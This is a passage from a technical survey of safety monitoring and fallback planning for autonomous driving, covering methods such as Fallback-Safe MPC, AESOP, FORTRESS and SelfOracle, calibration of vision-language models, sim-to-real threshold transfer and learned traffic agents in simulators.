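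### Planners that change while driving

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the weights, as Centaur does. Each update aims to make the perception outputs more confident and to reduce the gap between the car's current position and the position the planner predicted. The system keeps the update only if that gap shrinks. Under heavy artificial camera noise, the method reversed an average of 30% of the resulting increase in collision rate across six planners, while changing no more than about 0.02% of the weights in any of them.

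In most of these tests, a human had driven the car, so its position showed what a competent driver did. When the planner is driving, the car mostly goes where the planner sends it, so the comparison should reveal less. In a small closed-loop test with ten routes, the driving score still rose for all five planners, and collisions fell for three and stayed the same for two. However, where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best score.

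An adapting planner is harder to certify than a fixed one. Safety tests apply to a particular set of weights, but an adapting planner's weights depend on what the car has recently encountered. Two cars with the same software could respond differently to the same scene, and crash investigators would have to reconstruct the updates that preceded the crash. Fang and colleagues limit each update to a small range around a running average of recent weights. Since the average also moves, the weights can gradually drift far from the tested ones.

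Their acceptance test also checks agreement with past motion, not safety. When they used only the position gap to guide the updates, one planner's path error fell but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. Using both signals lowered the collision rate to 0.72%.

Engineers could reduce the problem by resetting the weights regularly, as Fang and colleagues do between scenes, or by setting a fixed limit on how far the weights can move from their tested values. They could also put an unchanging layer like SafetyNet's behind the adapting planner, because its checks work the same way whichever weights produced the path. The safety case would then rest largely on the layer's rules and the forecasts they use, and would not cover situations they miss, such as a police officer overriding a traffic light.

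## Planning so that a safe fallback always remains possible

An alarm is useless if the vehicle has no safe action left when it sounds. SafetyNet had a version of this problem when its planner drove close to oncoming traffic and used up room that the fallback later needed. A planner can avoid such situations by choosing only actions after which a safe fallback still exists, but the vehicle then has to drive more cautiously, even on trips when no alarm sounds.

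### How an alarm's delay limits speed

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. It also travels 15 metres for every second that the alarm is late. With a delay of one second, it therefore needs 37.5 metres of clear road. For a speed v, a delay t and a braking rate a, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A planner that always keeps this distance free must limit its speed to suit the clear road ahead. With 37.5 metres of clear road, the limit is 70 km/h if the alarm is immediate, 54 km/h if it takes one second and 34 km/h if it takes three. The limit applies even when no alarm sounds, so a slow monitor makes the car drive more slowly wherever the view is short.

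### Fallback-Safe MPC

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this kind of requirement into model predictive control (MPC), which replans after every step. The vehicles use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. If the network fails, they have only simpler measurements, such as speed.

The design depends on a recovery set. This is a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, using only the simpler measurements. For a delivery drone, it could consist of all states in which the drone has landed in a field. The planner then repeats these steps:

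1. It takes the network's estimate of the vehicle's state and allows for any error up to a fixed bound.
2. It computes a normal plan towards the destination and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set. The fallback plan must stay safe for every disturbance and estimation error within the assumed bounds.
3. It makes both plans start with the same action, which the vehicle carries out.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle continues with the second action of the fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner returns to step 1.

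Suppose the car from the braking example plans ten times a second and has 24 metres of clear road. Holding its speed for one step would leave 22.5 metres, exactly enough to stop, so the planner allows it. Holding its speed for a second step would leave only 21 metres, too few for any fallback plan to stop the car in time. At the second step, both plans must therefore start with full braking, even though no alarm has sounded.

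If a fallback plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step until the alarm, because the planner can reuse the rest of the previous fallback plan and add one action of the recovery controller at the end. This holds only while the estimation errors stay within the bound. A wider bound makes alarms less frequent but normal driving more cautious.

The monitor must therefore raise its alarm no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the bound. To calibrate it, the researchers record the monitor's score at exactly that step in every calibration run in which perception fails, and conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold. Using one score per run avoids having to model how successive scores depend on each other. The probability that the vehicle stays within its safety limits for the whole trip is then at least

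1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

Here δ is the permitted miss rate, n is the number of recorded failures, and D measures how much failures in operation differ from those in calibration. Even if D is zero, a total risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded failures. Engineers can collect them safely if they have an independent measurement of the true position, because they can then trigger the fallback as soon as the error exceeds the bound.

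### Tests with a drone and a taxiing aircraft

In one simulation, a drone had to fly across a road where it was not allowed to land. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed the drone down, and switched to a landing area on the far side once it found a path across. A second planner that looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed brought it down on the road. Fallback-Safe MPC had a perfect monitor, so this result concerns only the planning.

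The test of the full system used an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of that line. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

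The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor scored each camera image by a second network's error in reconstructing it. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more with the same mix of weather. The miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at permitted risks down to 5%. At a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have run off it.

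### From the runway to the road

Some of these assumptions suit cars well. Engineers know how a car responds to braking and steering, and its speed sensors keep working when a camera network fails. The recovery set is harder to transfer to cars. An aircraft can safely stay stopped on an otherwise empty runway, but another driver can hit a car stopped in its lane. Keeping 37.5 metres free in front of the car does not make the driver behind it brake in time.

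Other road users also make the bounds on disturbances hard to choose. If the planner allows for any oncoming driver swerving across the line at any moment, it may find no safe plan on an ordinary two-lane road. If it assumes drivers behave reasonably, it again depends on a forecast of what they will do.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of failure, a wrong estimate of the vehicle's own state. At the officer's junction, the car may locate itself to the centimetre and still misread the situation. If a new kind of failure occurs, D can be large, and nobody knows its value in advance. The published method also has no way to resume normal driving after an alarm, so every false alarm ends the trip.

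### AESOP: a fast detector ahead of a slow language model

Many unusual sights are harmless, and different hazards call for different fallbacks. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced AESOP, which uses a large language model to decide whether an unusual sight is hazardous and which fallback to use. Because the model can take seconds to answer, a much faster detector runs first.

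The fast detector works on a text description of the scene. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The anomaly score is high if this embedding is unlike those from earlier normal operation. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about one normal observation in 20 triggers an alarm. At ten observations a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds, although the alarms would cluster because consecutive images are similar.

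After an alarm, the large language model receives a description of the scene and outputs whether the robot can continue or which of several listed fallbacks it should use. Meanwhile, the planner keeps all of these fallbacks possible by making their plans share every action until the latest time the output could arrive. In practice, this usually makes the robot slow down while it waits.

Slowing down early shortens a car's stopping distance considerably. Suppose the answer takes 3.1 seconds. If the car holds 15 m/s while it waits and then brakes, it needs 69 metres to stop. If it slows at a gentle 2 m/s² during the wait, it needs 45 metres.

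In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. Fallback-Safe MPC, which does not allow for the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In tests with a real drone's computer, when the models reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. Newer models can be much faster, but AESOP's guarantee always requires a reliable upper limit on the delay.

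The published method also does not specify what happens if the answer comes too late. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a similar system for ships, in which the ship holds its position and notifies its remote operations centre if the model times out or gives an invalid answer. A car on a busy road has no equally safe default.

The planner can guarantee that a fallback is available, but not that the language model will select it, so a success rate of 100% does not mean that the model chose correctly. In a separate test with written descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 selected a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

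For road driving, Sinha and colleagues tested only anomaly detection, using scenes from the CARLA simulator with anomalies such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Embeddings from the language model Mistral detected 95% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%, but they were computed from perfect lists of the objects in each scene. Embeddings computed directly from the images detected 86% at the same false alarm rate. When the reference images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, the false alarm rate rose to 57% because the detector flagged unfamiliar scenery as anomalous.

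AESOP might well detect the officer at the red light, since "police officer standing in the junction" is an unusual description. The language model might also have learned that an officer's signal overrides the light. But it can only let the normal planner continue or pick a fallback from the list, and perhaps neither option includes following the officer's gestures.

### FORTRESS: finding places to fall back to

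In Fallback-Safe MPC and AESOP, engineers specify the recovery sets in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for suitable recovery areas during operation. Engineers supply only a general description, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car.

The slow computation runs before any alarm. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, marks places in the camera image that fit the description, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists what could go wrong in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system later treats a place as unsafe if the embedding of its description is closer to one of these dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions are. In a test with a walking robot, this method could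 distinguish a harmless ladder from one with a person standing on it.

After an alarm, FORTRESS's path planner searches for a route that avoids unsafe areas and leads to one of the stored places. If it finds none, it tries another place. On a drone's small onboard computer, checking a description took 0.01 seconds and finding a path took 1.3 seconds on average. A car at 15 m/s would travel about 19 metres in that time. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, FORTRESS doesn't restrict normal driving to keep a fallback within reach, so a safe route may no longer exist when the search begins.

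The CARLA test used a simulated drone that had to land on city roofs, some of them occupied by people, cars or fire engines. FORTRESS produced a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. It failed to find a plan only when every roof was unsafe. It also did better than two baselines, to which Ganai and colleagues had added their own method of finding landing places. The baseline adapted from AESOP avoided collisions but planned landings close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. The baseline adapted from Safe-Lang stayed 4 metres away from every detected object, dangerous or not, and often found no plan at all.

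The only test of FORTRESS that concerned cars used written scene descriptions. With one embedding model, FORTRESS recognised 83% of the dangerous descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. The language model o4-mini, asked directly whether each scene was safe, recognised 88% of the dangerous descriptions and 85% of the safe ones. The embedding model that did best for cars recognised only 51% of the dangers in the walking robot's data, while a different one recognised 82%. Engineers would therefore need examples of real dangers to choose an embedding model for each setting.

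FORTRESS also assumes that its destinations do not move, and it keeps a fixed distance from each danger. Ganai and colleagues mention that it does not yet cover merging into a lane of moving traffic as a fallback. On a motorway, a car may have to make such a merge to reach the hard shoulder.

### How far to trust the models' confidence

AESOP and FORTRESS both depend on models that are sometimes wrong, so it would help if a model's confidence fell when its answer was unreliable. The rule of falling back when the probability of failure exceeds c/L works only if the predicted probabilities match how often failures actually occur.

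In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested three general vision-language models and two built for driving, all with at most about 10 billion parameters. The models answered questions about road scenes, first with clear images and then with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for questions about objects in nuScenes scenes. AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score separated wrong answers from right ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

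| Model | Images | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (general) | Clear | 42.1 | 67.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (general) | Glare | 29.5 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (driving) | Clear | 35.3 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (driving) | Glare | 36.4 | 54.9 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B (driving) | Clear | 50.0 | 51.7 | 19.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B (driving) | Lens patches | 43.6 | 60.5 | 20.4 |

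Glare made Qwen worse on all three measures. Its accuracy fell by almost 13 points, and if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence stayed above 90%. DriveFusionQA became slightly more accurate in glare, but its uncertainty became less useful for spotting mistakes. Alpamayo became less accurate with patches on the lens, but its uncertainty became more useful for spotting mistakes. An engineer who checked only accuracy would miss these changes in how far the models' confidence can be trusted.

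On questions from French driving theory tests, corrupting the images changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. The AUROC was between 48.7% and 57.3% for every model and condition, so the uncertainty score was hardly better than guessing. An image-enhancement method raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clear images by 7.4 points but made its confidence less reliable. Answering questions is not the same as driving, and larger models may do better, but the tested models are the sizes that Mammen and colleagues consider practical for a car, given the limits on computing time.

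### Confidence learned from a larger model

A small model can also learn to estimate confidence from a larger one. In *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a large language model choose a driving action ten times for each scene and rate its confidence in each choice. An action's probability is the sum of its ratings divided by the sum of all ratings. For example, if the model chooses "cruise" seven times with a rating of 0.9 and "slow down" three times with a rating of 0.6, the probability of "cruise" is 6.3/8.1, or 78%. They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to output these probabilities directly, which it does in 0.07 to 0.19 seconds.

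The division removes any doubt common to all the votes. If all ten are for "cruise", its probability is 100%, even if each is rated only 0.3. Such a model's probabilities can show that several actions are reasonable, but they may not show that a scene is unfamiliar. The planner therefore works out a path for every action with a probability of at least 10% and doesn't use low confidence to trigger a fallback.

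On difficult scenes in the nuPlan simulator, where other vehicles followed their recorded paths, the system avoided serious failures in 89.3% of runs, compared with 85.7% for a version trained on single decisions. Most of this gain did not come from the confidence ratings, since adding them to a version that already used voting changed the success rate by between −0.4 and +1.5 percentage points across four test settings.

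*LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also reviews its collisions and unexplained stops and stores corrected explanations for later use. This raised success on the difficult scenes slightly, to 89.7%, and to 90.4% when the other vehicles could react. The paper reports that showing the small model similar past scenes improves its "calibration". The term here means agreement with the large model's probabilities, not with what happened on the road, so the small model also learns any overconfidence the large one has.

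Some driving models use a language model only in scenes that seem to need it. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises such designs because nobody has checked their decisions about when to use the language model against any measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. AESOP at least makes this decision with an explicit score and threshold.

Calibrating against real outcomes is a more direct solution. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the planned path onto the camera image and has a vision-language model assess whether it is safe. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to limit the probability of missing an unsafe path, even if the model's own confidence is unreliable. This limit holds only if new scenes come from the same distribution as the examples. The car must also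 keep extra distance free to allow for the model's response time.

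## Failure predictors calibrated in driving simulators: SelfOracle and its successors

Engineers need hundreds of failures to measure how many a monitor misses, and a simulator can produce them safely. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) used a simulator to develop SelfOracle, a failure predictor that has become a common baseline. SelfOracle needs only the camera image, so it works with any camera-based driving model. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) had already trained a predictor on real recordings, but it defined failure as a difference between the model's manoeuvre and the human driver's, not as a crash.

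### Reconstruction error

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from it. The list is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to use regularities in its training images. If those images all show sunny roads, it rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. SelfOracle averages this error over several frames so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

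To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution to the errors from normal drives. This distribution covers positive values and has a longer tail on the right. It suits the task because a sum of squared pixel errors roughly follows it. Its mean is α/β, where α is the shape and β is the rate. For one autoencoder, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the mean error was 0.038. The threshold is set so that, under the fitted distribution, the probability of a larger error equals the permitted false alarm rate. For this autoencoder, the threshold is 0.056 for a rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%.

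Averaging over the whole image makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose the officer at the red light covers 1% of the image, and the autoencoder reconstructs those pixels badly, with an error of 0.3. The average error rises only from 0.038 to about 0.041, well below all three thresholds.

### Results in the Udacity simulator

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in a simulator from the online school Udacity, with three driving models on three tracks. The models steered from camera images at up to 30 mph and had learned only from drives in good weather. They added darkness, rain, snow and fog to the test, alone or in combination, and varied the intensity over 60-second cycles. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it sounded within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

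The table gives the results over 72 simulations for the autoencoder that caught the most failures. The false alarm rates are shares of three-second windows.

| Target false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal drives | False alarms, added conditions | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32.2% |

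The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results do not support this. A rate of 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute in good weather, while the stricter setting gives about one every 25 minutes. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares image features with those of the training images, predicted only 32.7% of the failures at the 5% setting.

A score that separates failures from normal driving well can still be given a useless threshold. One version of SelfOracle, which predicted each image from the preceding ones, had an AUROC nearly as high as the best autoencoder's (0.915 against 0.924). But at the 5% setting it predicted only 9.8% of failures and raised no false alarms on normal drives, so the threshold set from the fitted curve was far too high.

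Requiring up to six seconds of warning made the predictions only slightly worse. This surprised Stocco and Calzana, who suggest that the test conditions may explain it. The tracks almost always had some bad weather or darkness, so many alarms may have been responses to those conditions rather than to an approaching failure. The researchers also computed the alarms from recorded images, so the cars never reacted to them.

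### Monte Carlo dropout on the same task

Because SelfOracle monitors only the images, it cannot directly detect a fault in the driving model. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) instead measures the driving model's uncertainty, using Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

Dropout randomly switches off units during training to keep a network from depending too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network repeatedly on the same image. The average of the resulting steering angles is the output, and their variance is the uncertainty estimate.

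Suppose four runs on a familiar road give 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, and four runs in snow give −3, 1, 4 and 6 degrees. The car steers by 2 degrees in both cases, but the variance is 0.005 on the familiar road and 11.5 in the snow. This is because each random selection of units acts as a slightly different network, and training makes these networks agree mainly on inputs similar to the training data. The variance also depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses, so a value such as 11.5 has no meaning without a threshold set for that network. The best setting in the study switched off 5% of the units and used 32 runs, and increasing this to 64 or 128 runs did not improve the results.

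The test covered 265 failures in the Udacity simulator, some in extreme or mild bad weather and others in sunshine with deliberately faulty driving models. Grewal and colleagues again set thresholds by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from normal drives. The table gives the percentage of failures predicted and, in brackets, the percentage of alarms that were real, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds.

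| Monitor | Extreme weather | Mild weather | Faulty driving model | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 (72) | 84 (44) | 57 (65) | 79 (60) |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96 (22) | 83 (26) | 95 (63) | 92 (37) |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 (42) | 92 (96) | 95 (100) | 96 (79) |

Dropout was much better than SelfOracle at detecting faulty driving models. In bad weather, it caught about as many failures as SelfOracle but raised far more false alarms. The two scored almost the same, 76 and 75, on a combined measure that gives extra weight to catching failures. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.5 for an ensemble of five networks.

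The ensembles did far better here than in the Shifts tests, where they could barely detect new cities and weather. The tasks differ, since a monitor here had to predict when a simple steering model would leave the road, often in weather that changed the whole image. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well every method would perform in practice, because Grewal and colleagues report each one at the threshold that scored best in the test, which a carmaker could not know in advance.

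### Unfamiliar images and wrong plans

In a simulator, the tester usually causes failures by making the images unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity scores predict those failures well. On real roads, a planner can also fail in scenes that look ordinary. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs.

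*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares failure monitors for a planner called VAD on real nuScenes recordings. A plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or caused a collision that the human had avoided. A density model that scored how unusual the camera features were had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing. A monitor trained on examples of failure, using only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path, reached 0.900. Adding the planner's internal features did not improve it.

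This test probably understates the value of detecting novelty, because the training and test scenes came from the same dataset and few test scenes may have been unfamiliar. The AUROC of 0.900 is also high partly because disagreement with a human driver is relatively easy to predict. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as coming within a metre of another road user, the AUROC fell to 0.703.

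### Adjusting confidence with anomaly scores

An unfamiliarity score can also correct a model's confidence instead of triggering an alarm directly. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested this on a small physical car on an indoor track. A neural network estimates the probability that the car will still be close enough to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. The method converts this probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divides them by a "temperature" T and converts the result back to a probability. The temperature is

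T = T₀ × exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

Here ρ rises from 0 to 1 with the reconstruction error, and δ does the same with anomalies in the car's motion and controls. Mao and colleagues fit T₀ and the two weights to data. For example, a confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. If T is 2, the log-odds fall to 1.47, a confidence of 81%. The estimated probability of failure rises from 5% to 19%, so a car set to slow down when that probability exceeds 10% would now slow down.

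The tests covered darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays, none of which had been used for fitting. The average calibration error was 0.274 without correction, 0.184 with the best existing method and 0.116 with the new method. Nearly all of the gain came from the reconstruction error and from averaging the prediction over each original image and eight altered copies of it. The score δ added almost nothing, because a steering fault soon takes the car to places where the images look unfamiliar too.

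The reconstruction error distinguished disturbed drives from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.830. Monte Carlo dropout scored only 0.485, so it does not work as well for every network and task as it did in the Udacity simulator.

Dividing by a temperature also keeps any confidence above 50% above 50%, so if the network wrongly predicts that the car will be safe, the method can make that prediction less confident but cannot reverse it. In darkness, the network's own AUROC for predicting safety fell from 0.944 to 0.676, and lowering its confidence does not restore the information missing from a dark image.

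### The arithmetic of rare events

In SelfOracle's tests with added weather and darkness, about 6% of the windows preceded a failure. The share is far smaller on a real road, so at the same detection and false-alarm rates, a larger fraction of alarms would be false.

Suppose a million windows include 100 dangerous ones, and a monitor catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises 80 true alarms. The other 999,900 windows produce 9,999 false ones, so only one alarm in 126 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, there can be only 80 false ones. The false alarm rate must then be

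80 / 999,900 ≈ 0.008%

or about one in 12,500 acceptable windows. With three-second windows, a million windows are about 833 hours of driving. A rate of 1% gives 12 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.008% gives one about every 10 hours.

A rate of one dangerous window in 10,000 is plausible for testing. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), the driving software openpilot came within a tenth of a second of a collision in roughly one of every 10,000 ten-second simulations. At that rate, SelfOracle's 5% setting would give 77 true alarms and about 46,000 false ones per million windows in normal conditions. The 1% setting would give 56 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones.

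Whether half of the alarms need to be real depends on how the car responds to them. Under the losses assumed earlier for the kind of fallback used in SafetyNet and Centaur, one real alarm in 126 is enough to justify slowing down on a quiet street, but not quite enough to justify stopping in a motorway lane.

Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 12,500, an engineer needs about 37,500 independent windows without a false alarm, or 31 hours of driving. SelfOracle's normal test drives lasted about three hours. A fitted gamma curve can still give a threshold for such a low rate, but that threshold depends on the far tail of the curve, where there are few or no recorded errors to check it against.

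### Why a simulator's threshold may fail on the road

Rendered images lack some of the noise, glare and changing light that real cameras record, so even a normal real road can raise the reconstruction error. In the gamma example, if every error rose by 0.01, the threshold set for 1% false alarms would produce about 6%. The share of failures caught may also differ on real roads, because it depends on which failures the tester chose to create. SelfOracle's result covers bad weather and darkness, but not police officers. The tester also decides how often failures occur, so the share of alarms that are real in a simulator is a poor guide to the share on real roads.

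A threshold's false-alarm rate can change even between simulators. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot monitor whose threshold was set for 1% false alarms in the simulator Genesis. In another simulator, MuJoCo, the rate stayed at 1% on flat ground but rose to as much as 7% on rough ground.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with its simulated twin. They trained three types of driving model separately for each environment. The steering angles had similar distributions in both, but the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout was generally higher on the physical car. This difference in uncertainty was negligible for one model, small for another and large for the third. They did not test an alarm, but a threshold set in the simulator would presumably have raised more false alarms on the physical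 car, at least with the third model.

Failures also differed between the simulator and the physical car. When the researchers corrupted the camera images in 285 ways across the three models, the results were equally severe in both environments in 58% of cases, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. Simulated uncertainty was still useful for ranking tests. Of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the physical car failed 21 of the 42 with higher uncertainty and four of the other 44. A simulator may therefore help to decide what to test on the road even if its thresholds don't transfer.

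Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found even sharper differences with another small car. On one obstacle course, a camera-based model failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones. In an unfamiliar room, it passed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones. A monitor calibrated on the simulated failures would have learned from obstacle-course crashes that did not happen in reality, and would have had no examples of the real failures in the unfamiliar room.

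### Recalibrating with real data

Resetting a threshold for false alarms requires only normal drives, which are easy to collect. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tried this with a walking humanoid robot in *RAPT*. They trained a monitor in simulation to reconstruct or predict the robot's sensor readings, then reset its thresholds using three one-minute runs of the real robot. The reset removes constant differences between simulation and reality, such as sensor noise and motor delays. In 78 real trials, 63 of them with faults or disturbances such as pushes and extra loads, the monitor detected 89% of the anomalies.

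Only 15 of the trials were normal, too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 15 runs, the true rate could be as high as 18% of runs. A car would also need far more than three minutes of data, since its normal driving includes night, rain and many kinds of road. Engineers would have to check that the recordings contain only normal driving, or the new threshold could accept situations that the monitor should detect.

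Recalibration on normal drives also leaves the miss rate unknown, and newer monitors still rely on simulation to estimate it. *EvoEye* (2026), for example, monitors Baidu's Apollo driving software but was tested only in CARLA, in two types of scenario. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a possible compromise, mixed reality, in which a real car drives on a real track while software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. This reproduced the real failure rate in every scenario, including the three failures in the unfamiliar room that the simulator had missed. The method could supply realistic failures for calibrating a monitor without real collisions, though the study did not include a monitor.

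## Learned road users in the simulators that test driving software

A simulator that tests how a car makes decisions in traffic needs other road users, and their behaviour affects which crashes happen. The simplest way to supply them is to replay a recording of real traffic. The simulator puts the car under test into the recorded scene and moves everyone else along the paths they originally took.

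Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, explain why replaying recorded traffic is misleading. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the car behind still follows its recorded path and hits it, which makes the traffic seem far more aggressive than real traffic. Rule-based agents, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which uses a formula to set a car's speed from the traffic ahead, tend to be too accommodating. Learned agents should fall between the two, but during a test they can meet situations that their training didn't prepare them for, just as a planner can.

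### How a learned agent is trained and run

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, compared six learned models, and the three with the fewest collisions work much like language models. One of them, SMART, has a fixed vocabulary of short pieces of motion instead of words. Training and running such a model takes these steps:

1. In training, the model receives a map and the recent motion of everyone in a recorded scene. Training raises the probability of the piece of motion that each road user took next.
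2. To start a test, the simulator loads a real scene with about one second of recorded motion.
3. The planner under test chooses the car's next move.
4. For every other road user, the model outputs a probability for each piece of motion, and the simulator draws one at random.
5. Everyone moves, the new positions become part of the model's input, and the simulator returns to step 3.

The random draws let one scene produce many futures, and they also introduce the errors that build up over a run. In training, the model receives only recorded motion, but in a test it receives its own earlier outputs. A slightly odd move puts an agent in a slightly unusual position, where its next move is likely to be worse.

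Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of straying into an unfamiliar position, and never recovers once it does. At ten steps a second, it spends on average 4% of an eight-second run in unfamiliar positions, and 31% of an 80-second run. If it always recovered after one step, the share would be about 0.1% for both runs.

Montali and colleagues found that Wayformer, a trajectory predictor, controlled simulated agents less realistically when it made new forecasts more often. Its realism score was 0.575 at two forecasts a second but fell to 0.338 at ten, when its own errors entered its input more often. One remedy is closed-loop training, in which the model drives during training and learns to return towards the recorded path.

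Forecasting less often also hides errors, but it means agents don't respond to what the tested car does between forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found that agents generally reacted better when they replanned more than once a second, though the best rate depended on the model.

### When the tested car does something new

*ReactSim-Bench* contains 2,636 scenes in which the test car departs from its recorded path. A learned planner proposed alternative paths, and the researchers removed those that stayed close to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible or caused no conflict. People checked the rest. The car mainly changes its timing in 937 scenes, its position across the road in 900, and its direction in 799.

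The table gives the average number of road users per scene that hit the test car and were at fault. In the middle column, the model also controls the test car, as in most earlier benchmarks.

| Agents | Model controls the test car | Test car takes the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded playback | – | 0.983 |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
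| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

Collisions became 11 to 15 times as frequent for the three best models. One cause is unfamiliar behaviour, and another is that a model can coordinate all the vehicles to keep them apart only when it controls every one. CATK, which is SMART with extra closed-loop training, was more realistic than SMART but reacted no better to the new paths.

An ordinary test would have fewer such collisions, because Zhang and colleagues chose scenes with a conflict and the test car follows its path without ever braking for anyone. The benchmark measures safety and obedience to traffic rules, not how closely agents behave like people. Agents that always gave way would score very well, although they would make a reckless planner look safe.

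### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known test of simulated agents is the Sim Agents Challenge, which Waymo launched in 2023. It measures how closely the agents behave like people, using about 45,000 test scenes. Entrants receive roughly one second of each scene and submit 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users.

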